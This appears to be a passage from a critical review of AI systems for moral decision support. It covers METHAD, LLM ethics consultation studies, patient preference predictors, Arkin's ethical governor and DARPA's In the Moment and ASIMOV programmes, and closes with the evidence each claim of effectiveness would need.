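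Despite its later high score for refusals, METHAD at first rated treating competent patients against their will between 0.3 and 0.6 too high. In most of its training cases, a safe and very beneficial treatment was the right choice and the patient usually wanted it, so the algorithm had few examples from which to learn that a refusal could outweigh the benefit. The team reduced the problem by adding more variations in which autonomy decided the outcome. They could do so because ethicists largely agree about competent refusals. A similar error about futile treatment would be much harder to spot. A competent patient's right to refuse also shouldn't depend on how many examples of it a training set contains, so a hospital could protect that right with a fixed rule and use the map only for cases the rule leaves open.

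Meier and colleagues measured only agreement on paper cases. The systematic review *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* lists METHAD as implemented, but only as a "proof of concept".

### What the commentators objected to

*METHAD*, the project's website, lists more than two dozen groups of authors who have commented on the program. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, argue that because its inputs are subjective, its advice would vary with who entered them. They also think it is biased towards treatment. METHAD counts 0.5 and above as approval, so it has no neutral result. It considers outcomes twice, once as benefits and once as harms, and it leaves out fairness. Their own approach scores the agent, the deed and the consequences separately, and scores anything unknown as zero. They would at first let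 a machine decide only when all three scores point the same way.

A hospital could easily fix the missing midpoint by treating values from 0.4 to 0.6 as undecided. The double weight on outcomes is a stronger objection. METHAD's early tendency to override competent patients is consistent with it, although the shortage of such cases in the training data also explains that error.

Meier and colleagues' paper contains partial answers. They say that a number shows which cases are borderline and need more scrutiny, and that users can add, remove or change nodes to suit local law and culture. They also want staff to be able to override the program, and they plan no unsupervised use. These measures don't solve the problem of subjective inputs, and they acknowledge that bias can enter through the people who supply the data. Their later reply, *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?*, listed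 on PhilArchive, separates criticism of how they built METHAD from the question of whether hospitals should use such systems.

### METHAD and ChatGPT

Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, compares METHAD, his team's program, with ChatGPT. He does not score them against each other, because METHAD's inputs and outputs are numbers while a chatbot's are text. His main example comes from Rahimzadeh and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT in 2023. In it, a woman in labour refuses a caesarean section, although a complication threatens both her and the baby.

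ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles. Meier thinks it handled beneficence and justice well but made serious mistakes about autonomy and non-maleficence. It repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically indicated. It also implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake would be ethically equivalent to overriding it to save the baby. Meier holds that only the danger to the baby could outweigh her refusal. Many doctors and lawyers would say that a competent woman may refuse even then, so the correct answer is less certain than the chatbot's error.

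Both systems had trouble with a competent patient's refusal of a very beneficial treatment. They differ more in how people can check them. An ethicist can inspect METHAD's weights to see whether autonomy counts for as much as she thinks it should, but the program gives no arguments for its answers. ChatGPT gives plenty, though they may not reflect how it reached its answer. It also gave no definite answer about what the obstetrician should do, as is often the case with commercial chatbots, and Meier points out that people sometimes need one.

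Meier's ideal tool would give a precise number and a verbal justification for it. The justification would help a surgeon check the number only if it reflected how the tool actually reached it. Meier concludes that both kinds of system may already be useful for teaching, but that people should make the real decisions for now. He also says METHAD's 75 per cent is far too low for clinical use.

### Language models as ethics consultants

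Newer language models have faced larger tests than one caesarean. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, gave three models 44 invented cases about patient autonomy, each with a yes-or-no question, and compared the answers with the majority view of five physicians at the Mayo Clinic. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

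κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching answers and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Gemini matched the physicians on half the cases and had a kappa of 0. The team then adjusted the prompts until they could get no further improvement:

| Model | Matches before adjustment | κ before | Matches after adjustment | κ after |
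|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 27 of 44 | 0.32 | 39 of 44 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 26 of 44 | 0.14 | 40 of 44 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 0 | 38 of 44 | 0.73 |

The team adjusted the prompts and measured the improvement on the same 44 cases, so the scores after adjustment don't show how the models would do on a new patient. One of the adjustments also gave away the answer by raising an issue that a surgeon would need the model to point out. In that case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, though not urgently. Gemini first said that the surgeon could proceed. The team then had ChatGPT rewrite the question to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini said no because the girl's parents had not agreed.

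Before any adjustment, the three models agreed with one another (κ = 0.73) nearly as well as the physicians did (κ = 0.77). The models' agreement was therefore a poor sign that a physician would agree with them.

*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison of models, put 60 short dilemmas to five models three times each. Twenty dilemmas were about clinical practice, and the rest were about technology, research and public health. Pairs of models gave the same answer 79 per cent of the time. Since most answers were "no", chance alone would produce about 54 per cent agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.55. Llama-3-8B, a small model, endorsed the proposed action in only 17 per cent of its answers, while the other four did so in 39 to 44 per cent.

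| Model | Same answer in all three runs | Median confidence it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 0.85 |

Gemini reported the most confidence but gave inconsistent answers to one dilemma in ten. Claude reported the least and never changed its answer, although it refused to answer one dilemma. Clinicians shouldn't use a model's stated confidence to decide how far to trust its moral advice. Mitsuyama and colleagues set no correct answers, so their study shows how much the advice depends on the model, but not which model gives good advice. Half the scenarios were 18 words or shorter, so they lacked much of the detail of a real consultation, which involves a chart, a family and several days of disagreement.

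Local rules are another difficulty. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, on 986 questions drawn from Chinese regulations on reproductive ethics. All eight were poor at citing the relevant rules and at expressing empathy, and the study concluded that they could not safely counsel patients on their own. The test measured compliance with one country's regulations. Even a doctor who disagrees with those regulations, and would not want a model to follow them, has to know what they are. A model that can't cite them doesn't help her look them up.

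None of these three studies tested what clinicians did with the answers or what happened to any patient.

### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

When a patient can't decide and has left no usable instructions, a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to choose as the patient would have chosen. In a 2006 review, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates predicted patients' preferences correctly 68 per cent of the time, mostly in hypothetical scenarios. Shalowitz and colleagues then proposed a statistical predictor and, according to Mugu and colleagues, claimed that it would be better than relying on surrogates. Later versions are called the Patient Preference Predictor. The program predicts that a patient would want what similar people say they would want.

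Suppose 80 of every 100 people like the woman with the gangrenous foot would refuse an amputation. A program that predicted refusal for all of them would be right 80 times, more than 68, but it would be wrong about all 20 who would accept the amputation. A son who knew his mother might be wrong more often overall and still recognize that she was one of the 20.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that such a program disrespects autonomy because it relies on statistics about other people. Courts are similarly reluctant to judge individuals by group statistics. If 80 of the 100 people at a concert had climbed the fence to avoid paying, a judge would not fine one of them merely for being there, even though that person was probably guilty.

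Brian Earp and colleagues designed a successor, the personalized patient preference predictor (P4), to meet this objection. It would use a language model and material from the patient's own earlier treatment decisions to create a "digital twin". This is a better kind of evidence, but as Mugu and colleagues describe it, the claim that P4 is superior rests on its use of this personal material, not on a measured comparison with families. Many people have also made few serious medical decisions before the one to be predicted, and someone who chose physiotherapy over knee surgery hasn't revealed much about whether she would want to have a foot amputated.

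Even a perfect prediction of a patient's choice would not be her consent. A patient who consents can first ask questions and set conditions, and she can change her mind before the operation. A surgeon can learn something about her values from a prediction that she would have agreed, but she hasn't given anyone permission. Defenders of prediction can fairly reply that a surrogate's decision isn't the patient's consent either, and that someone has to decide. This is a good reason to show the surrogate the prediction as evidence, but a weak reason to replace the surrogate, whom the patient may have chosen and whom the doctors can question. If the patient is competent, the prediction has no role, because the doctors can ask her.

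Combining such a predictor with METHAD would be risky because METHAD's inputs include the surrogate's recommendation and how well informed the surrogate is. If a hospital entered the predictor's output there, the autonomy node would treat a statistic about other people as the patient's own will.

### Why choices about kidneys resist simple models

Both METHAD and the preference predictors assume that a fairly simple model can capture how people decide. To examine this assumption, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). Each participant compared three pairs of imaginary patients and explained their choices aloud. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, dependents, time on the waiting list and criminal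 record.

Many earlier systems score each patient with a weighted sum of the patient's features and choose the patient with the higher score. Some participants did add up points roughly like this, but much of the participants' reasoning didn't fit the formula. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. One thought that having any children mattered greatly but that having a second did not, whereas a fixed weight counts the second child as much as the first. Others counted dependents only if they were young, so the weight of one feature depended on another.

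A designer can repair these problems by redefining the features. Ignoring small differences, as several participants did, causes a deeper one. Suppose someone gives the kidney to whoever gains more years of life if the gap is at least five years, and otherwise to whoever has waited longer:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Years on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 1 |
| Bill | 17 | 3 |
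| Carl | 14 | 5 |

Bill beats Ana and Carl beats Bill, because each gap is only three years and so the longer wait decides. But Ana beats Carl, because the gap between them is six years. No scoring formula can reproduce these choices, since Ana's score would have to be both higher and lower than Carl's. A program perhaps shouldn't copy people's rules exactly, because a rule like this one is reasonable for any one pair but can't choose among all three.

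Four of the 20 participants changed their minds while explaining their judgments. One had said that the number of hours a patient could work shouldn't matter, then realized they were using it as a sign of quality of life. A model trained on the first answers would reproduce opinions that participants soon abandoned. Six participants were unsure of some judgments, and some wanted more information.

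Keswani and colleagues conclude that a moral model should be built for each individual and should reason as that person does. The interviews support the claim that people reason in different ways, but they don't show that simple models predict badly, because the study didn't measure prediction. A formula might match most of a person's choices without following their reasoning. That could be enough to forecast what the public will accept, but it would explain the person's choices poorly. The participants were also laypeople with nothing at stake, and some confused what they would do with what they thought the policy should be. Seventeen of the 20 wanted AI used cautiously. One liked the idea for the troubling reason that a person who did what the computer said would "not have to feel regret or guilt about it".

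### A tool for deliberation

Félix Lozano, a researcher in Valencia, proposes that these systems should help people deliberate and leave the judgment to them. His argument, which Europa Press reported in October 2026, draws on discourse ethics, the view that a norm is justified only if the people it affects could accept it through rational dialogue. In a hospital, staff and patients would need to be able to understand a recommendation, trace where it came from and dispute it. Patients, clinicians and ethicists would also help design the system, and clinicians would remain responsible for the decision. Lozano offers a framework but reports no trial of it, so there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions.

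METHAD might work better as a way to show colleagues where their judgments differ than in the role its designers gave it. Suppose the surgeon rates the woman's capacity as "moderate" and the night nurse rates it as "full". If METHAD recommends the amputation with the surgeon's rating and recommends against it with the nurse's, they learn that their disagreement is about her capacity and not about the value of her life, and they can then assess her capacity. The subjective inputs that make METHAD's verdicts unreliable would be useful for this purpose.

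Meier is still right that people sometimes need a definite answer. A team with an hour to decide can't consult everyone affected, and the patient may be unconscious. Discourse ethics is hardest to apply to unconscious patients, since they can't take part in the dialogue. Somebody must speak for them, and a preference predictor could at most give that person more to consider.

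## Systems tried in defence

METHAD can only advise, but researchers have also designed military software that could veto an action. Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech built a well-known example, the ethical governor, with funding from the US Army Research Office. In a 2009 book, Arkin had hypothesised that autonomous robots could eventually fight more humanely than people. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes the governor together with an ethical adaptor, which restricts a robot's weapons after it causes unexpected harm.

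### The ethical governor

The governor is a guard that sits between a robot's control software and its weapons. Its name comes from the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. When the control software proposes to fire, the governor checks that:

1. Someone has authorized lethal force and taken responsibility for it, and there is a military need.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
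3. No prohibition applies. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the mission's rules of engagement.
4. At least one obligation applies, meaning that the rules of engagement require an attack on this kind of target.
5. Some combination of weapon, aim and release position keeps the expected harm to civilians in proportion to the target's military importance.

If any check fails, the robot doesn't fire. The governor also reports any broken prohibition to the robot's planning software and the human operator. Each rule has a logical form that the program can test, a plain description and a legal origin, so the operator can read why the robot didn't fire.

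This test is stricter than the one in GRACE, whose guard accepts any action that fits at least one permissible kind. A strict guard suits a weapon better than it suits TherapAI, because a robot that wrongly holds its fire usually does less harm than one that wrongly shoots. The exception is a robot protecting people from an attack.

Arkin and colleagues tested a prototype in MissionLab, a program for simulating robot missions. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, a drone detects a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where its orders allow it to attack. The control software proposes a strike, but the governor blocks it because the soldiers are close to the cemetery, which counts as a cultural landmark. The explanation it reports is faithful but narrow. Because the rule protects only the cemetery, it would no longer block a strike once the soldiers had moved far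 enough away.

In another simulated mission, the drone finds an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor searches for a place to release a bomb that would spare both buildings and finds one, although the blast could still kill the people in the taxi. The search minimizes civilian deaths, while a table of invented values sets how many are acceptable at each of five levels of military importance. The highest level permits even high collateral damage, so whoever assigns the level before the drone takes off makes much of the moral decision.

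### Guilt as a number

The ethical adaptor deals with harm that the governor failed to prevent. After each strike, the robot estimates the damage from its sensors and from reports by people on the ground. If the estimate exceeds the robot's prediction by more than a set margin, the adaptor increases a variable that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they stress that the robot feels nothing. Criticism from human operators can also raise the variable.

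Leaving out a threshold for the individual robot and an adjustment by the operator, the formula is:

added guilt = *a* × Σ (*σ*ₖ × *β*ₖ)

Each *β*ₖ is an amount of one type of harm, *σ*ₖ is the weight for that type, and *a* is a factor that falls as the mission becomes more important. In the published example, a robotic helicopter bombs an enemy unit and expects no harm to civilians. Two civilians die and a building is badly damaged:

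| Type of harm | Amount | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the mission allowed | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the mission allowed | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The amounts in the last two rows are coarse measures of how badly the robot underestimated the harm. The products add up to 77. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75 and the added guilt is 57.75.

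Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, which is lower for more destructive weapons. A guilt of 57.75 is enough to disable the bombs, so the helicopter uses missiles on its next target. The missiles also kill more civilians than it predicted, which raises its guilt to the maximum of 100 and disables all its weapons. It can still do reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission, but an operator can override the weapon restrictions by explicitly accepting responsibility and submitting to an external review.

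Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily to show that the mechanism works, so the structure of the calculation matters more than the exact numbers. Unexpected harm accounts for 75 of the 77 points, and the two deaths themselves for only 2. If the robot had correctly predicted the deaths and the damage, and the governor had accepted them as proportionate, the robot's self-assessment would have added no guilt. The adaptor therefore responds much more to bad predictions than to civilian deaths. It also responds less when the mission is more important. A strike that caused the same harm would add 77 points in a mission of low importance and 38.5 in one of high importance.

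The adaptor learns from experience only in a limited sense, because it doesn't identify why a prediction was wrong. If the helicopter's camera had mistaken a wedding party for soldiers, a smaller weapon might kill fewer people the next time, but the camera could make the same mistake. Arkin and colleagues wanted a review after each mission to add new prohibitions, which would be closer to the case-based feedback in GRACE, but they had not yet built this part. They defend the mechanism on the grounds that it can only make a robot less destructive during a mission. That is an advantage over most learning systems, but it depends on accurate damage reports, since civilian deaths that nobody discovers don't increase the robot's guilt.

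### Recognizing a combatant

The governor can apply its rules only to facts that the robot has established. A rule against shooting wounded soldiers does nothing if the robot can't tell a wounded man from one taking cover. Critics of such systems regard establishing these facts as the hard part, and Arkin and colleagues largely agree. They assume that a robot can identify targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty, but acknowledge that when they wrote, robots couldn't yet do this in most situations.

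A classifier with a high accuracy rate can still be dangerous. Suppose a town has 2,000 adults, 100 of them fighters, and the software correctly labels 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians. It flags 95 fighters, but also 5 per cent of the 1,900 civilians, which is another 95 people, so half of those it flags are civilians. If the governor treated each flag as 95 per cent certain, it could approve attacks on all 190 people, and its records would show that it had followed every rule.

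The governor's certainty threshold is supposed to prevent this, because a robot that is too unsure of a target could manoeuvre for a better view instead of firing. But the threshold helps only if the robot estimates its certainty correctly. In this town, a flagged person has a 50 per cent chance of being a fighter, and the robot would need a rough estimate of how many residents are fighters to calculate that.

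Arkin replies that people also find it hard to judge whether a target is legitimate in the fog of war, and expects that robots may one day do better. Arkin and colleagues mention robots' faster processing, wider range of sensors and data from many vantage points. These advantages would probably help a robot find a camouflaged tank. They would help less in deciding whether a man carrying a rifle is a fighter, a night watchman or a farmer, because a better camera can't show his role or intentions.

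The Naval Postgraduate School's work on the ethical control of unmanned systems relies more on people. Its researchers put ethical constraints into the mission orders so human supervisors can check them before a robot sets out. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Defense Department would use the governor, and that researchers get "little or no feedback" after handing in a project.

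### In the Moment

The governor applies rules that lawyers have already written. In March 2022 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced In the Moment, a programme for decisions that it believed had no agreed answer, such as which of two casualties to treat first when experienced medics disagree. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), the programme's manager, Matt Turek, describes difficult decisions as those where trusted people disagree, no right answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values make the choice harder.

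Developers normally test a program by comparing its answers with the correct ones. Turek's alternative comes from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ or a tumour ends, so researchers compare a program's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw. If the program's outline usually falls within that range, they consider it comparable to a human expert. In the Moment would likewise compare a program's decisions with the range of decisions that experts make.

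The analogy is imperfect because medics who disagree about triage may hold different values, whereas radiologists who outline a tumour differently are making small errors about the location of a real edge, which a surgeon may later find. Comparing a program with a range of expert opinion also can't reveal a fault that the experts share. If every medic in the comparison group favoured soldiers from their own unit, a program that did the same would look normal.

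In this method, researchers present a medic with hard cases and use her choices to measure her decision-maker attributes, which are tendencies such as avoiding risk or sticking to protocol. They then steer a program towards the same profile and use an alignment score to measure how closely its decisions match hers. Turek (2024) explains in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* that the score should help establish appropriate trust in a program, where trust means a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to it.

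### Steering a language model

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, published 62 written triage scenarios for testing the second step. Cognitive scientists wrote them so that the options would show a high or low level of one of six attributes:

| Attribute | What someone high on it tends to do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rules even when an exception seems sensible | 3 |
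| Fairness | Treat people alike, whatever their group or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Accept a somewhat worse average result if outcomes vary less | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stay with the current patient instead of switching to a new one | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour patients who behaved well or weren't to blame | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Save as many people as possible, even if that means withholding care from some | 21 |

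Each scenario's author labelled its options, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. A model's answer counts as correct if its label matches the target, so a correct answer is not necessarily medically right or one that any actual medic chose.

Some of the labels depend on interpretation, although Hu and colleagues intended them to be obvious. In one scenario, a medic and an inexperienced soldier have six casualties. They can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance of survival. Or they can treat three each, giving the medic's patients a high chance and the soldier's a low one. The second plan is labelled "high risk aversion". If the moderate, high and low chances are 50, 90 and 10 per cent, and each patient's survival is independent of the others', both plans save three people on average. The standard deviation of the number of survivors is √(6 × 0.5 × 0.5), or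 about 1.22, for the first plan and √(6 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.73, for the second. The label is right if risk means variation in the number of survivors. A medic might still call the second plan riskier because it leaves three people with a low chance of survival.

To steer a model, Hu and colleagues wrote a prompt that defined the attribute and described how someone high or low on it behaves. They ran the model five times with the target prompt and five times with the opposite prompt. Each answer under the target prompt added a vote for the option chosen, and each answer under the opposite prompt subtracted one.

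Suppose the target is high fairness. Under the high-fairness prompt, the model chooses option A three times and option B twice. Under the low-fairness prompt, it chooses A all five times. The system subtracts the low-fairness votes from the high-fairness votes, which gives A a score of −2 and B a score of 2. It therefore picks B, even though the model chose A more often under the high-fairness prompt. This can be sensible because an option that the model prefers under both prompts may have little to do with fairness.

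However, the voting makes the system's explanations unfaithful. The system displays the reasoning from one randomly selected run that chose the winning option. In this example, that would be one of the two runs that disagreed with the majority, and its reasoning would not include the five subtracted votes that decided the outcome.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for high and low targets:

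| Model | No steering (high / low) | Prompt only (high / low) | Prompt and voting (high / low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 60.6 / 39.4 | 58.3 / 38.6 | 46.5 / 48.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.9 / 45.1 | 68.9 / 54.8 | 75.0 / 75.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5 / 45.5 | 73.0 / 64.2 | 80.5 / 84.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4 / 50.6 | 79.6 / 76.1 | 83.0 / 86.4 |

An unsteered model has no target, so its losses on low targets cancel its gains on high ones. Steering worked well for three of the four models and failed for Falcon. For the largest model, five votes from the target prompt alone were no better than a single answer, so the subtracted votes produced the improvement. All four models were small and are now old.

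Newer models didn't do much better with prompts alone. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents software for comparing steered models side by side and tests it on the same scenarios. Steering raised the accuracy of a newer Mistral 7B from 50 to 75.0 per cent and that of Llama 3.3 70B, which is ten times larger, from 48.6 to 74.1. Kaleido, a model that estimates which values are relevant to an option and whether they support it, had the best result, 82.6 per cent, but got only half the fairness answers right. Steering was less successful when models had to answer opinion polls as people from a particular region, education level or income group would, and raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy only from 58.6 to 58.8 per cent. A prompt that describes a tendency probably guides a model better than one that names a group whose members disagree with one another.

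### What the military medics preferred

The programme then tested whether medics would trust software that decided as they did. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 of the 75 people recruited from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. Fifty-two of the 75 were combat medics, and most of the others were nurses, paramedics, emergency technicians or physician assistants. McVay led the programme's own evaluation team, and her co-authors include developers of the steered models.

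The team measured four attributes. Merit focus is the tendency to prioritise patients according to how morally responsible they are for the situation. Affiliation focus is the tendency to favour patients with closer ties to one's own unit. The other two are how much a medic prioritises her own safety when there is danger, and whether she searches for more casualties or stays with the ones she has.

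Steered programs matched their targets significantly better than an unsteered baseline on all four attributes. They also did better than the baseline when the target combined all four attributes of a real participant, and the result held for different language models. Each participant then saw decisions by programs that were closer to or further from their own profile and rated how much they trusted each one.

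Alignment correlated only weakly with trust (0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for combinations), accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation. Yet when participants had to delegate to either the aligned program or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. These results are compatible, because a medic who trusts one program only slightly more than another, for example rating them 4.1 and 4.0, will still pick the first whenever she has to choose.

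The medics were choosing between two programs, with no option to decide for themselves or ask a colleague, so the 85 per cent doesn't mean that they would hand over that share of their decisions. DARPA's original plan had included a human triage professional as a control, and evaluators would not have known which decisions came from a person. That comparison would be better evidence of whether medics want such a program at all.

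The study shows that developers can steer a model towards a person's measured tendencies and that people then prefer to delegate to it, but it doesn't show that the decisions were right or that casualties would receive better care. A medic who underestimates internal bleeding might well prefer a program that does the same. The ratings also don't measure appropriate reliance, since nobody had established which decisions were wrong.

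McVay and colleagues also report that the attribute scores predicted what people did in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated. This supports the claim that the scores capture real tendencies, though they don't report in their summary how strong the effects were. It doesn't show whether a medic should follow those tendencies or resist them.

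### The conflict with medical neutrality

Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded soldier before another. The article covers enemy wounded as well as a medic's own side. Unit membership and blamelessness are not medical reasons, but a program with a high affiliation focus would put members of the medic's unit first, and one with a high merit focus would put blameless patients first.

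In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. An unsteered model treats the thief first because of his injuries, but the model steered towards high moral desert treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit". The Convention doesn't govern a street robbery, but the same steering on a battlefield could leave a badly wounded prisoner waiting while a medic treats a less seriously injured comrade.

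The alignment score can even penalize a program for following the law. Suppose each attribute runs from 0 to 1, and the score is 1 minus the average gap between the medic and the program. With invented numbers:

| | Merit focus | Affiliation focus | Personal safety | Search or stay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | – |
| Program that resembles her | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
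| Program that ignores blame and unit | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

The program that ignores blame and unit matches her exactly on the two attributes where she may use discretion, but it gets the lower score because it doesn't reproduce her favouritism.

The programme responds that these cases have no agreed right answer. Experienced people make different choices, so software that imposed one set of values on everyone would misrepresent how experts decide. Commanders' intentions also vary from one situation to another. DARPA devoted one of the programme's four technical areas to policy and to legal, moral and ethical expertise.

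This reply works for some of the attributes, because Article 12 doesn't tell a medic how much danger she must accept to reach a casualty, or when to leave one patient to look for others. The reply is much less convincing for blame and unit. Turek contrasts triage with driving, where traffic signs and the rules of the road give right answers. But states agreed on a rule for the order of treatment in 1949, so by that standard it has a right answer too, at least when one patient's need is clearly more urgent. If medics still disagree, some of them may be breaking the rule. When two patients' needs are equally urgent, a medic could treat whoever is nearest first.

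A better defence is that measuring a bias doesn't endorse it. An army could use the assessment to show medics that they favour their own unit, and developers could set merit and affiliation focus to zero in every program. But McVay and colleagues also matched programs to participants' actual scores on all four attributes, and treated a closer match as better alignment. A safer design would first sort patients by medical urgency, with a guard to block any departure from that order, and let a medic's profile affect only the remaining choices.

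Explanations could make it harder to notice that a model's answer depends on a setting somebody chose. In one of Hu and colleagues' scenarios, an ambulance crew has loaded a wounded robber when it learns that the shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. A model steered towards continuing care keeps the robber in the ambulance and explains that it is wrong to judge by patients' actions whether they deserve care. The moral desert prompt instructs a model to make that judgment. A medic who saw only one of these answers might take it for a settled principle.

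### Insurance choices and cyber defence

Researchers in the programme have tried the same approach on decisions with less at stake for other people. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with an older kind of AI that reasons from past cases. Each system chose health insurance plans for three imaginary people with different tolerances for risk: Alex, who avoids it (0.0); Brie, who is moderate (0.5); and Chad, who welcomes it (1.0).

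The older system looks up the past cases most similar to each available choice and uses them to estimate how much risk tolerance that choice implies. It then picks the choice *d* with the smallest gap:

| estimated risk tolerance of *d* − target |

If four plans had estimates of 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, it would choose the second for Brie. It learned from 5,000 cases. The language models had no training cases and used Hu and colleagues' prompts and voting.

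On 1,000 test questions for each person, the older system and GPT-4 both scored 89.2 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 89.5. The difference is nine answers out of 3,000, from a single run. The language models were almost perfect for Alex and Chad but much weaker for Brie, at roughly 70 per cent judging by their overall scores. The older system did better for her. Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe in words without borrowing from the descriptions of the extremes, whereas the older system can aim for 0.5 or 0.6 directly. This matters for triage too, because few medics are likely to be at either extreme.

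Another program produced the correct answers by calculating the risk tolerance each plan implied, so the experiment doesn't show that either system could predict a real customer's choice. Insurance is still a more suitable use for this kind of alignment than triage. Someone who chooses a high deductible mostly takes the risk herself, so her attitude to risk is a better reason for the choice than a medic's preferences are for deciding which stranger gets treated.

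The programme has since moved to cybersecurity in its second phase, according to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), an account by Kitware, one of the contractors. DARPA had originally planned for Phase 2 to cover mass-casualty events. In cybersecurity, defenders have to balance keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running. If an intruder is copying patient records from a hospital's server, for example, disconnecting the server protects the patients' privacy but may leave doctors without records they need.

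Kitware has also changed its software so that a language model scores each option on the relevant attributes and a separate statistical formula uses the scores to make the recommendation. A person can inspect the scores and the formula, which is better than seeing the reasoning from one randomly selected run. However, the model may base its scores on something other than the reasons it writes down.

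According to Kitware, DARPA wants to increase the share of decisions that people delegate to AI from 60 per cent in Phase 1 to 85 per cent. Kitware doesn't explain how the 60 per cent relates to the 85 per cent of forced choices in the medics' study. More delegation is a questionable target because it rewards developers for making a program persuasive as well as for making it good. If a security team discovered a serious flaw and sensibly delegated less, the programme's central measure would fall.

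### ASIMOV

Another DARPA programme, *ASIMOV* (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), tries to measure the ethics of autonomous systems without matching them to one person. It aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a proposed use of an autonomous system is and how ready a given system is for that use. Keeping these measures separate is sensible, because a single ethics score would hide the fact that a drone might be ready to attack an isolated radar station at sea but not a vehicle in a crowded street.

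DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach. One went to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing* reports another, worth $8 million, for the company COVAR. According to the same article, the programme is meant to create an "ethical autonomy language" in which testers could describe how difficult a situation is. DARPA asked bidders to systematically break down ethical values, propose ways to measure them and build a prototype system for running the tests.

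Such a benchmark would still depend on the moral judgments of the people who write it. They could rate the funeral strike as easy, because the cemetery is marked on the map and the rules forbid an attack there. Or they could rate it as hard, because the soldiers' families may be there and the drone can't tell them from the soldiers. A governor that only checks the map would look ready under the first rating but far from ready under the second.

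## What a convincing demonstration would have to show

A developer who says an ethical decision-support system works could mean at least five different things. Each claim needs its own test, because a system can pass one test and fail the others.

| Claim | Test it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Its verdicts are sound on cases it hasn't seen | Experts judge new cases without knowing the system's answers | Agreement on cases it learned from |
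| Its explanations are true | Testers change the facts an explanation cites, and facts it leaves out, and see whether the advice changes | Readers find the explanations convincing |
| Learning improves new cases without spoiling settled ones | The old and new versions judge the same fresh cases and a locked set of settled ones | A higher average score |
| People decide better with the system than without it | A random draw decides which clinicians get the advice, some of which is wrong | Users like or trust the advice |
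| Patients benefit in real use | A randomized trial on ordinary wards | Good results with volunteers and imaginary patients |

GenEth's agreement with ethicists and METHAD's 75 per cent result are relevant only to the first claim. In the Moment measured which programs medics trusted and chose, but this doesn't establish any of the five claims.

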